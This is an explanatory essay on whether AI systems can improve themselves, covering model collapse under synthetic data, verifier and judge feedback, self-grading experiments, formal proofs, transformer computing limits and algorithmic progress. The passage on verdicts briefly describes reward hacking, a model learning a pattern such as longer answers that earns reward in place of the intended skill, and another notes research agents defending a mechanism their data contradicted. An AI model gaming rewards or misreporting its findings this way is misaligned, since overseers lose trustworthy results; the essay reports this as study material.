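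Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study a generator that sees an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. An adversary may add any of the generator's earlier outputs to the stream, including its mistakes. If one fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate language without replay, the same number is enough with it. If the number may depend on the language, replay makes the task impossible for some collections of languages. If the generator only has to succeed eventually, with no limit set beforehand, it can do so despite replay for any collection that can be put in a numbered list.

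### How much outside data is enough

Laboratories can also keep adding outside data. Let *P* be the distribution a model should learn, and let αₜ be the share of *P* in the training mixture at step *t*. If the successor fits the mixture perfectly, then

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ

Subtracting *P* from both sides gives *Q*ₜ₊₁ − *P* = (1 − αₜ)(*Q*ₜ − *P*). Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ, so after *t* steps the fraction of the initial error that remains is

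(1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁)

A constant share of 10% removes about 90% of the error in 22 steps. The share can also shrink from step to step. If no share equals 1, the product of (1 − share) over all steps tends to zero exactly when the shares sum to infinity.

Two shrinking schedules show the difference. With αₜ = 1/(*t* + 2), the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and their sum grows without bound. The remaining error after *t* steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … = 1/(*t* + 1), so the model converges to *P*. With αₜ = 1/(*t* + 2)², the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, and their sum converges to about 0.64. The remaining error is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)), which tends to one half, so half the initial error never goes away even though some outside data arrive at every step.

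The first schedule uses more outside data than it appears to. After *t* steps, *Q*ₜ is the unweighted average of one copy of the initial model and *t* copies of *P*. A laboratory would get the same result by adding equal batches of outside data to a growing store, because each new batch is a smaller share of the store than the last.

These schedules contradict a claim in the January 2026 version of *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) that "inevitably degenerative dynamics" follow as αₜ tends to zero. Zenil argued that a model with ever less outside data loses variety and that its picture of the truth drifts like a random walk. Each update does come to resemble pure self-imitation, but the corrections can still add up, just as the terms of 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. In a later version, Zenil and colleagues list the original claim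 as one of two "formulations that are too strong" and accept that the total correction can be unlimited even when the share of outside data shrinks to zero.

Drift can still occur when samples are small, because the mixture formula assumes a perfect fit. Suppose each generation learns from only 1,000 new examples, discards the old ones, and draws a share 1/(*t* + 2) of the new ones from outside. By generation 10,000, only about one batch in ten contains an outside example, and resampling noise builds up faster than these rare examples can correct it. The model's estimate of any fixed probability converges if the shares sum to infinity and the number of outside examples per generation grows without limit.

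Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, found the exact condition for avoiding collapse in a system that keeps all its data. Their model fits a bell curve in one or more dimensions to a pool that receives an unlabeled mixture of real and synthetic samples at each step. The real share of each new batch is multiplied by the batch's weight in the whole pool, and the fitted curve converges to the truth if and only if these products sum to infinity.

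Any constant share of real data is enough, however small. With equal-sized batches, a share that falls as 1/*t* is too small, because the weight of each new batch in the pool also falls roughly as 1/*t*. The product of share and weight then falls roughly as 1/*t*², and the sum of these products is finite. A share that falls as slowly as 1/ln *t* is enough.

Convergence can be too slow to be practical, though. If more than half of each batch is real, the squared error in the estimated mean falls at the same rate as with purely real data. If only 10% is real, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 1% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. Detecting synthetic samples helps greatly in such cases. With a million samples and a real share of 5% to 10%, a perfect detector would make the pool equivalent to about a thousand times as many real samples as it would be without one.

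Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on a standard set of small pictures. Later models scored better than the first when each batch included some fresh real images. Without fresh real images, later models never beat the first, though their scores stayed within bounds. When the share of real images was small, improvement eventually stopped, which the bell-curve theory does not predict. Imperfect fitting is one possible cause. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the error from truncating the diffusion process is enough to make successive models drift, even with a constant share of fresh data.

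### Which training practices meet the premises

The theorems that predict complete collapse apply to a developer who trains each model only on the previous model's unselected output and discards all earlier data. Ordinary pretraining on web text is different because new crawls contain human writing and developers can keep the old ones. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) points out that frontier laboratories already hold large collections of text from before machine-written text became common. The slow rates that Turgeman and Tirer derived are a more realistic concern, since a growing share of synthetic text can make each new crawl much less useful.

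Training a student on the output of a fixed, stronger teacher doesn't meet the premises of the impossibility results, because the target is not the student's own distribution. The student can improve until it has learned what it can from the teacher. If developers then train the next model only on the student's output, the system is closed. Selecting outputs with a verifier also breaks the premise of pure self-imitation, because the successor learns from a different distribution than the one its predecessor produced.

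A training loop can also be closed because its evaluator is trained on its own output. Li and colleagues trained a judge, a model whose scores aren't guaranteed to be correct, to decide whether replies met requirements such as being concise. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements and was trained each round on its own earlier verdicts. Li and colleagues kept the replies the same throughout, but the judge accepted fewer of them every round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its individual criticisms looked plausible, and the drift was visible only because the replies hadn't changed.

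## Feedback from checkers, environments and experiments

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated loop that builds on its own earlier results. In every round, the loop may still take in signals from verifiers, critics and teacher models that the learner did not produce.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to one algebra problem. Twenty reach the right answer, 50 make the same sign error, and 30 go wrong in other ways. A successor that fits all 100 perfectly will still be right only 20% of the time. If a program instead compares each final answer with the correct one and discards the 80 that differ, a successor that fits the remaining 20 perfectly will solve this problem every time. The model wrote all of the training text, and the program added only 100 yes-or-no verdicts from outside.

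Li and colleagues describe two ways to use the verdicts. Rejection sampling filters the training data, as in the example. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on all its attempts, and the reward controls how each attempt changes the weights. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.2. Each right solution then counts +0.8 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one counts −0.2 and becomes less likely. If all 100 attempts fail, the average is 0, so every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

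### The information in a verdict

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely. If a fraction *p* of attempts pass, and the learner can't tell beforehand which ones will, the average is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With a 1% pass rate, a verdict gives an average of 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. A pass gives 6.64 bits but comes only about once in 100 attempts, and a failure gives almost no information because the learner expected it. The learner therefore needs about 12 verdicts to get as much information as it would from one verdict on a problem it solves half the time. At a pass rate of one in a million, it needs about 47,000.

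Low pass rates also waste computation. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem with a 1% pass rate, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail, which gives the reinforcement learning method above no training signal.

Verdicts can teach a model even though a written solution contains thousands of times more bits. One reason is that the model can already write the right answer and only has to learn which of its answers is right. Twenty bits are enough to single out one candidate in a million. Li and colleagues add that all correct solutions get the same verdict, so the model isn't trained to match someone's wording. They argue that learning favours whatever part of a signal is easiest to pick up. This would also explain reward hacking, in which a model learns a simple pattern that happens to earn the reward, such as writing longer answers, instead of the intended skill.

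### Measurements, proofs and judgements

Measurements can give a system facts about the world that it couldn't have derived. If nobody has measured the melting point of a new alloy and no theory predicts it, the system has to melt some to find out. A proof checker adds no facts beyond what its axioms and rules imply, and a learner with unlimited computing time could predict all its verdicts. The arithmetic above applies to learners with limited time, which can't predict them all but can use the checker to recognise the one valid proof among a million failed attempts.

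Running a program can show both what follows from its code and how the hardware performs. The code and input determine whether a sorting routine returns the right list, but how long it takes on a new chip also depends on the chip. Li and colleagues list among the successes loops that tune low-level code for particular hardware. These loops check that the code is correct and then time it.

Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals by reliability. Verifiers such as proof checkers come first, followed by software tests, which can miss errors on untested inputs. Judges, whose approval does not guarantee correctness, come third, and a model's own confidence comes last. In the papers they surveyed, the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement used the most reliable signals, although they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

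In the Mirror Loop study, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to restart progress.

### When a model can grade itself

A person who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a finished grid in a minute. A model that is likewise better at recognising good answers than at producing them can improve by training on the answers it approves. Yuda Song and colleagues formalised this idea for language models in *Mind the Gap* (2024) as the generation–verification gap, which is the average improvement in a model's answers when the model selects among them using its own judgement.

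The gap is positive only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Models often fail to do this on factual questions. A model that misremembers where a poet was born will probably also approve the wrong town, because it answers and checks from the same memory.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model can improve using its own judgement. It used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is lying and Bob must be a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves.

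Google's Gemma 3 models wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of the judgements approved it and as bad if at least 60% rejected it. The rest were discarded as ambiguous. Each model then trained to prefer its good solutions to its bad ones. In the comparison runs, an oracle with the correct answers labelled the solutions instead. Most runs trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

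| Model and training | Accuracy before | Own verdicts | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 4 billion, small puzzles and then larger ones | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| 12 billion, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| 12 billion, revising after its own criticism | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% (without revision) |

In the first three rows, the model's own verdicts gave about 60% of the oracle's improvement. Adding revision raised this share to 87% for the larger model, though the oracle might also have done better with revision. A model with 1 billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% with its own verdicts, but reached 12.5% with the oracle's.

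Better labels helped more than additional rounds of training. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 44.1% after three self-judged rounds, but 53.2% after one self-judged round followed by one round with oracle labels.

Qi and colleagues also gave the model 32 attempts at each puzzle and measured the share of puzzles it solved at least once. This share was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three self-judged rounds, although accuracy on a single attempt had risen by 13 points. The training mostly made the model more consistent at puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Qi and colleagues did not publish the same figure for the oracle runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether correct labels would have enabled the model to solve new puzzles.

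The 4-billion-parameter model was initially a poor judge of solutions. Shown 50 right solutions and 50 wrong ones, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so only 55% of what it accepted was right. A round of closed-loop training on its own verdicts improved both its solving and its judging. It then accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so 78% of what it accepted was right.

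The gains on general mathematics problems were much smaller, such as from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard test. Qi and colleagues suspect the model couldn't tell plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning on open-ended training questions, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of changing the questions. The model also had less room to improve because it started at a much higher score.

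### Why self-rewarding can help and then fail

Some methods reward a model for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. For example, a model might give the right answer 60% of the time on 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, it might give the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is then 48%. Training for agreement pushes the model towards always giving its most frequent answer, which raises accuracy to 60% but no further. Meanwhile, the reward rises to its maximum on all 100 questions. On the other 40, the model no longer produces the right answer at all, so extra attempts can't recover it.

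This explains an early gain followed by a plateau, but accuracy can also decline in real runs. It eventually did when Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero, a method by Chengsong Huang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues that attributes such failures to confidence-based rewards, which most strongly reinforce the mistakes a model makes with the highest confidence. They also describe image-and-text models that learned to give consistent answers while making too little use of the picture.

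A reliable reward doesn't rule out collapse. In a study by Lin, models learned to write code from a reward that checked the result. Their success rate still rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, and two standard methods of limiting how far training moves the weights did not prevent the fall. Self-reward is therefore one of several causes of collapse, so a developer can't assume that the evaluator was at fault when a loop collapses.

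### Repeated attempts with an imperfect checker

With a perfect verifier, more attempts make success more likely. A model that is right on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one right answer in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500.

An imperfect checker changes this. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, *s* the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and *f* its false-positive rate, which is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the accepted answer is right with probability

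*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but the accepted answer is no more likely to be right. For a checker that never rejects a right answer, the figures are:

| Chance that an attempt is right | False-positive rate | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
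| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0 | 100% |

A checker that works well on easy problems can thus be nearly useless on hard ones, where the wrong answers it accepts outnumber the right answers. The untrained Gemma judge accepted 52% of right solutions and 42% of wrong ones. If those rates held across the whole test, using that judge to select answers would raise accuracy from 31% to about 36%, however many attempts the model made.

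Checking each answer several times helps if the judge's errors are independent. A judge that wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers at random will accept the same bad answer three times in a row only 0.8% of the time. If the judge misses a particular flaw every time, repetition doesn't help. Li and colleagues similarly argue that random errors in a training signal tend to cancel out, while systematic ones add up. Training on the accepted answers also makes the model produce more answers with the flaw the judge misses, so the false-positive rate can rise as the loop runs.

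### The Riemann hypothesis, in a box and outside it

In Schaul's 2024 example, a sealed system learns from the verdicts of a proof checker, such as Lean, until it proves the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, found by working with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no conventional paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

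Torres summarises a *Quanta Magazine* account of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started Claude on an easier version of the setting, then led it to one where two ideas might combine. Alpöge's account also says that Claude proposed an essential idea near the end.

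The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added it while developing the theory of the Riemann zeta function for the library. Mathlib is the only library that Alpöge's code builds on directly. The proof also uses a great deal of published mathematics. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao, on a first look, found that it draws on much of the Langlands programme, which connects number theory with other fields, and on arithmetic geometry. Any published theorem that Mathlib lacked had to be proved in the new code, because the result assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed this by compiling all 175,187 files and checking the proof with a second, independently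 written program.

Lean established that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the day after the release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers had accepted it, so mathematicians could trust the proof before they understood it. Within five days, a team at Anthropic, again using Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that the shorter version also passed the checks.

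Schaul was right that the answer already followed from the axioms, and the proof needed no new measurement of the world. The agent in the box could also start with the same published mathematics. But Alpöge guided Claude for months, and nobody could guide the agent in the box once it had started. The proof therefore doesn't show whether verdicts alone would have been enough.

People also had to make sure that Lean was checking the right statement. Experts in number theory had vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which no proof checker could have done. Torres cites Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Lean's acceptance guarantees the formal theorem, but it is no evidence that the written argument is sound.

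### Evaluators that have to improve

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

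Some tasks in AI research have a definite test and others don't. A laboratory can test whether a new training method reaches a given score with less computation. It has no such test for whether the score still measures something worth improving, or whether a line of research deserves a year of work. A correct result can also hide bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe AI agents that rediscovered physical laws in a simulation and would have passed a check of the answer alone, even though they defended a mechanism that their own data contradicted.

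Some researchers therefore try to improve the evaluator inside the loop. One approach is to have the system rewrite its own marking criteria as it learns. Another, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, develops agents and their evaluators together. The risk is that the learner and the evaluator drift in the same direction. Li and colleagues point out that an evaluator that changes freely with the learner no longer supplies an outside signal, even if a diagram shows them as separate components.

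Testing an evaluator's judgements against later results can keep them grounded in evidence from outside the system. A judge of research proposals could predict which experiments will work, and the experiments would then show how often it was right. This check takes as long as the experiments do and covers only the proposals that somebody carries out.

Human opinion is a quicker standard, but Yang and colleagues expect it to become less informative as models approach the level of their supervisors. SoundnessBench, a test that Chen and colleagues discuss, compares models' verdicts on 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, with the reviewers' scores for soundness. All twelve leading models tested were too optimistic. The test can identify a model that judges worse than the reviewers, but a model that judged better would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

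## Programs on a fixed machine

A loop with a perfect verifier still has to run on a computer. Suppose the computer is deterministic, receives nothing from outside and has *n* bits of memory, counting every part that can change, such as disks, processor registers and the clock. The machine then has at most 2ⁿ states, and each state determines the next. If it hasn't halted after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will go through the same sequence forever. The program is stored in that memory too, so every version of itself that it could write is contained in one of those states, and there can't be an endless series of better and better versions.

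This limit is far too distant to matter in practice. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, and the number of states it allows has about 2.4 billion digits. A machine taking a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to go through every state of just 100 bits, and about 800 times the age of the universe for 128 bits, enough to store sixteen letters. The argument also doesn't establish how good the program is when it stops improving.

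### Energy and speed

Yampolskiy's list of objections also includes physical limits on computation, and Yampolskiy cites the biophysicist Hans Bremermann among those who worked them out. Another well-known limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that is

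1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Nvidia's B200, a processor for AI data centres, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase about 150 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Even if every operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would use about 150,000 times the minimum. The minimum applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept enough information to run its calculations backwards could in principle go below it.

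Bremermann's limit, derived from Einstein's *E* = *mc*² and quantum mechanics, caps the processing speed of a kilogram of matter at *c*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, where *h* is Planck's constant. The B200 processes about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, counting 16 bits per operation. No ordinary computer could get near the limit, because it would have to use its entire mass as energy for signalling.

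These limits apply to every machine anyone could build. A program that can't change its hardware has a much lower limit, since no software can make a B200 exceed its rated speed. How far such a program can improve depends on what its architecture can compute and how well it uses the operations available to it.

### What a transformer computes in one pass

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, the model gathers information for each position in the text from other positions, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. The designers fix the number of layers, so a model with 100 layers processes both a ten-word question and a ten-thousand-word question in 100 rounds.

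That is a restriction when a task has many steps that depend on each other. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups *n* times. The obvious method is to follow the ball through all *n* swaps in order. Some long tasks have shortcuts. For example, if a lamp starts off, it is on after *n* flicks of the switch only when *n* is odd, so nobody has to track each flick. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the cups.

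*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the formal results, which compare transformers with circuits whose depth stays the same as the input grows. If the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length, one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits of moderate size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. If the number of bits per value is constant, one pass can solve only problems that such circuits can solve without majority gates. Those circuits provably can't compute, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1.

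Complexity theorists believe that a class called NC¹ is slightly larger than TC⁰. If they are right, the cup problem is outside TC⁰. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, nobody had proved even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The strongest claims about what one pass can't do therefore rest on conjectures, though well-supported ones.

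### Written steps and outside memory

A model can work around its fixed depth by writing intermediate results and reading them back, a method called chain of thought. Each new token goes through all the layers, so a thousand written tokens allow a thousand further passes in sequence. In the cup game, the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, so it only has to work out the effect of the next one.

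Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(*t*) be the problems that some transformer can solve with *t* written steps. Let TIME(*t*) and SPACE(*t*) be the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve within about *t* steps or *t* cells of memory. Then

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

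where *n* is the length of the input. A second upper bound is that a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in about *t*² + *n*² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For particular numbers of steps, this gives:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cup game, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
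| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof of the first inclusion, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, whose head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each token records one step of the machine. The transformer can't store the tape, so it reconstructs the symbol it needs from these records. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote.

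The proof needs precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length. This growth is slow, since 20 bits can number a million positions and 21 bits can number two million. The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, along with small changes to the standard architecture that the upper bounds don't need. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses constant precision but requires the network's width to grow with the logarithm of the length. Both papers show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

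A model in use has fixed precision and a fixed context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Cui, Wei and He argue in *Position* (2026) that most proofs of transformers' unlimited power concern a family of ever larger models. For a single model, they find that the deciding factor is what the surrounding software does with text that no longer fits:

- If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the whole system is only a finite-state machine. It can't check sums of numbers of every length.
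- If the software keeps the text in a queue and slides the window along it, the system is as powerful as a computer whose memory grows in proportion to the input.
- If the model can read and write external memory, the system can carry out any computation.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reach a similar conclusion. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, partly because its codes for token positions eventually repeat. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem, because the effect of changing one token on the final output shrinks roughly in proportion as the input gets longer. The model therefore can't keep giving high probability to an answer that depends on a single digit. An agent made of transformers, a memory and a few simple tools can do arithmetic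 on expressions of every length.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that the window has to grow with the memory a computation needs, not with its running time. A long calculation with few intermediate results can therefore fit in a small window. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that running the layers *L* times before each token can, within limits, further divide the window size by *L*, along with the number of tokens written. The total work stays about the same because each token takes *L* times as much computation.

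On a closed machine the external memory is finite too, so the whole system still has at most 2ⁿ states. But a model that can write notes and use a file system can do much more than one that must answer immediately, even with the same hardware and weights. A system that can edit the software around its model could make this change itself.

### Spending more computation on each answer

Inference scaling means having a model use more computation per question, through longer reasoning or more attempts. On a fixed machine, a system that takes 100 times as long on each question answers a hundredth as many in the same time. Chen and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues, who found that revising and searching for answers can work better than using the same computation on a larger model.

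DeepSeek's report on its R1 models (January 2025) gives a typical measurement. On competition mathematics problems, the model R1-Zero scored 71.0% with one answer per problem and 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Going from 1 to 64 answers takes six doublings, so each doubling added about 2.6 points on average. When the ARC Prize organisation tested OpenAI's o3 on abstract puzzles in December 2024, the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

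At a steady 1.6 points per doubling, ten more points require 76 times as much computation. At 2.6 points, they require 14 times as much. If the problems vary widely in difficulty, each doubling should add a roughly constant number of points. For example, if a tenth of a test takes about 10 attempts per problem, another tenth about 100, and another about 1,000, each further tenth takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. The curve must flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%.

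Gains can be much larger if there is a reliable way to pick out the right answers. The smaller Gemma model in the Knights and Knaves experiment solved more than twice as many puzzles in 32 attempts as in one, but most of that gain would disappear if the model had to choose among the answers itself, because its judgement is unreliable. Parallel attempts also don't replace long reasoning on step-by-step tasks, because 64 short answers to the cup game contain no more sequential steps than one short answer.

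The price of a given score can fall quickly. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same kind of puzzles at $11.64 per task, compared with an estimated $4,500 for o3 at its larger budget a year earlier. Prices also reflect newer chips and commercial decisions, so not all of this 390-fold fall came from better models. Models get cheaper to run partly because laboratories can train a new model on the good answers that an older one reached after long reasoning. The new model then needs less computation to reach them, so the extra computation spent on the old model produces a lasting improvement.

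### Better algorithms on the same hardware

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from a published estimate that better algorithms had reduced this computation by a factor of about 22,000 over the same period, and tried to trace the reduction to particular inventions. Their small-scale experiments, together with estimates from other papers, accounted for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation.

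How much computation a better algorithm saves depends on the size of the machine. On a computer of the size researchers used in 2012, the inventions of the following decade would have reduced the computation needed by far less than a factor of 22,000, so that estimate can't be used as a forecast for a system that never gets new hardware.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that improved the software used to train its own underlying models. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators run and score the results, and a database keeps promising versions for further changes. The system found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel (a low-level routine) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

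The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time would have saved only that much. If 1% more computing leads to 1% more discoveries of this kind, feedback from the first round adds a gain of only 0.01% in the second. The saving in labour may matter more to the research loop, since AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

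AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention routine by up to 32.5% and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future Google chip, an improvement that existing machines cannot use.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger savings at other companies. The payments firm Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers, and Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up both the training and the use of its models of molecular forces about fourfold. At Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind chose which successes to publish, but larger savings elsewhere make sense because Google's engineers had already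 optimised Gemini's training heavily, and less optimised software has more waste to remove.

### Savings that stay the same and savings that grow

A kernel that runs 23% faster saves the same fraction of its running time on a job of any size. Such savings end when there is no waste left to remove. Yampolskiy imagines applying a program optimiser to its own code. The optimiser might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon reach a version it can't improve.

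Other algorithms save a larger fraction as the problem grows. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices instead of 64, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applying AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent of *n* from about 2.807 to 2.792. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, it takes at most about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

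Researchers had hoped to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication to 2, so that multiplying matrices would take little more computation than writing down their entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint on 24 November 2026 with a partly machine-checked proof that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. If the proof holds, no method can reach 2. With 10¹⁸ multiplications, the schoolbook method can handle matrices with a million rows. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 would allow 100 million rows. Storing such a matrix takes 20 petabytes at 16 bits per entry, so a fixed machine would probably run out of memory first.

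Experts have been wrong about some limits. *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) discusses OpenAI's method for multiplying *n*-bit integers in fewer than about *n* log *n* steps, which most specialists thought was the minimum. The new bound is *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) for some small positive constant ε. If ε were 0.01, the formula would give about 3% fewer steps for billion-bit numbers, and a larger constant factor could easily cancel that reduction.

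The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, had a similar history. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that needs fewer operations than the standard algorithm's *n* log *n*, but only in what Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls a "VERY theoretical sense". In November it released a preprint that puts the minimum at about *n* times the square root of log *n*, with a formal proof in Lean that an outsider has since rechecked. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that this result applies to linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so reaching the minimum would reduce the number of operations about 4.5-fold if the constant factors were equal. According to the preprint, no program of this kind can save much more.

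None of these algorithms computes anything that the old ones couldn't have computed with enough time and memory. Chen and colleagues describe a formal result that a system which only revises itself internally, a finite number of times, stays within its current level of computational power. This is because a program together with all its rewrites is still a program. Ordinary computers can already run any program that fits in their memory, so the result rules out machines that solve the halting problem, but a rewrite could still finish in an hour a calculation that would otherwise have taken a century.

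## Buying and building more compute

A laboratory whose model sells well can spend the revenue on more chips, or have the model help design better ones. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate it grows by a factor of more than three million in a decade, so the premise of fixed hardware has been false for as long as large language models have existed. How fast the hardware can grow still matters, as does whether software improvements depend on that growth.

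Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production, of which the software loop is the quickest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

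### From money to experiments

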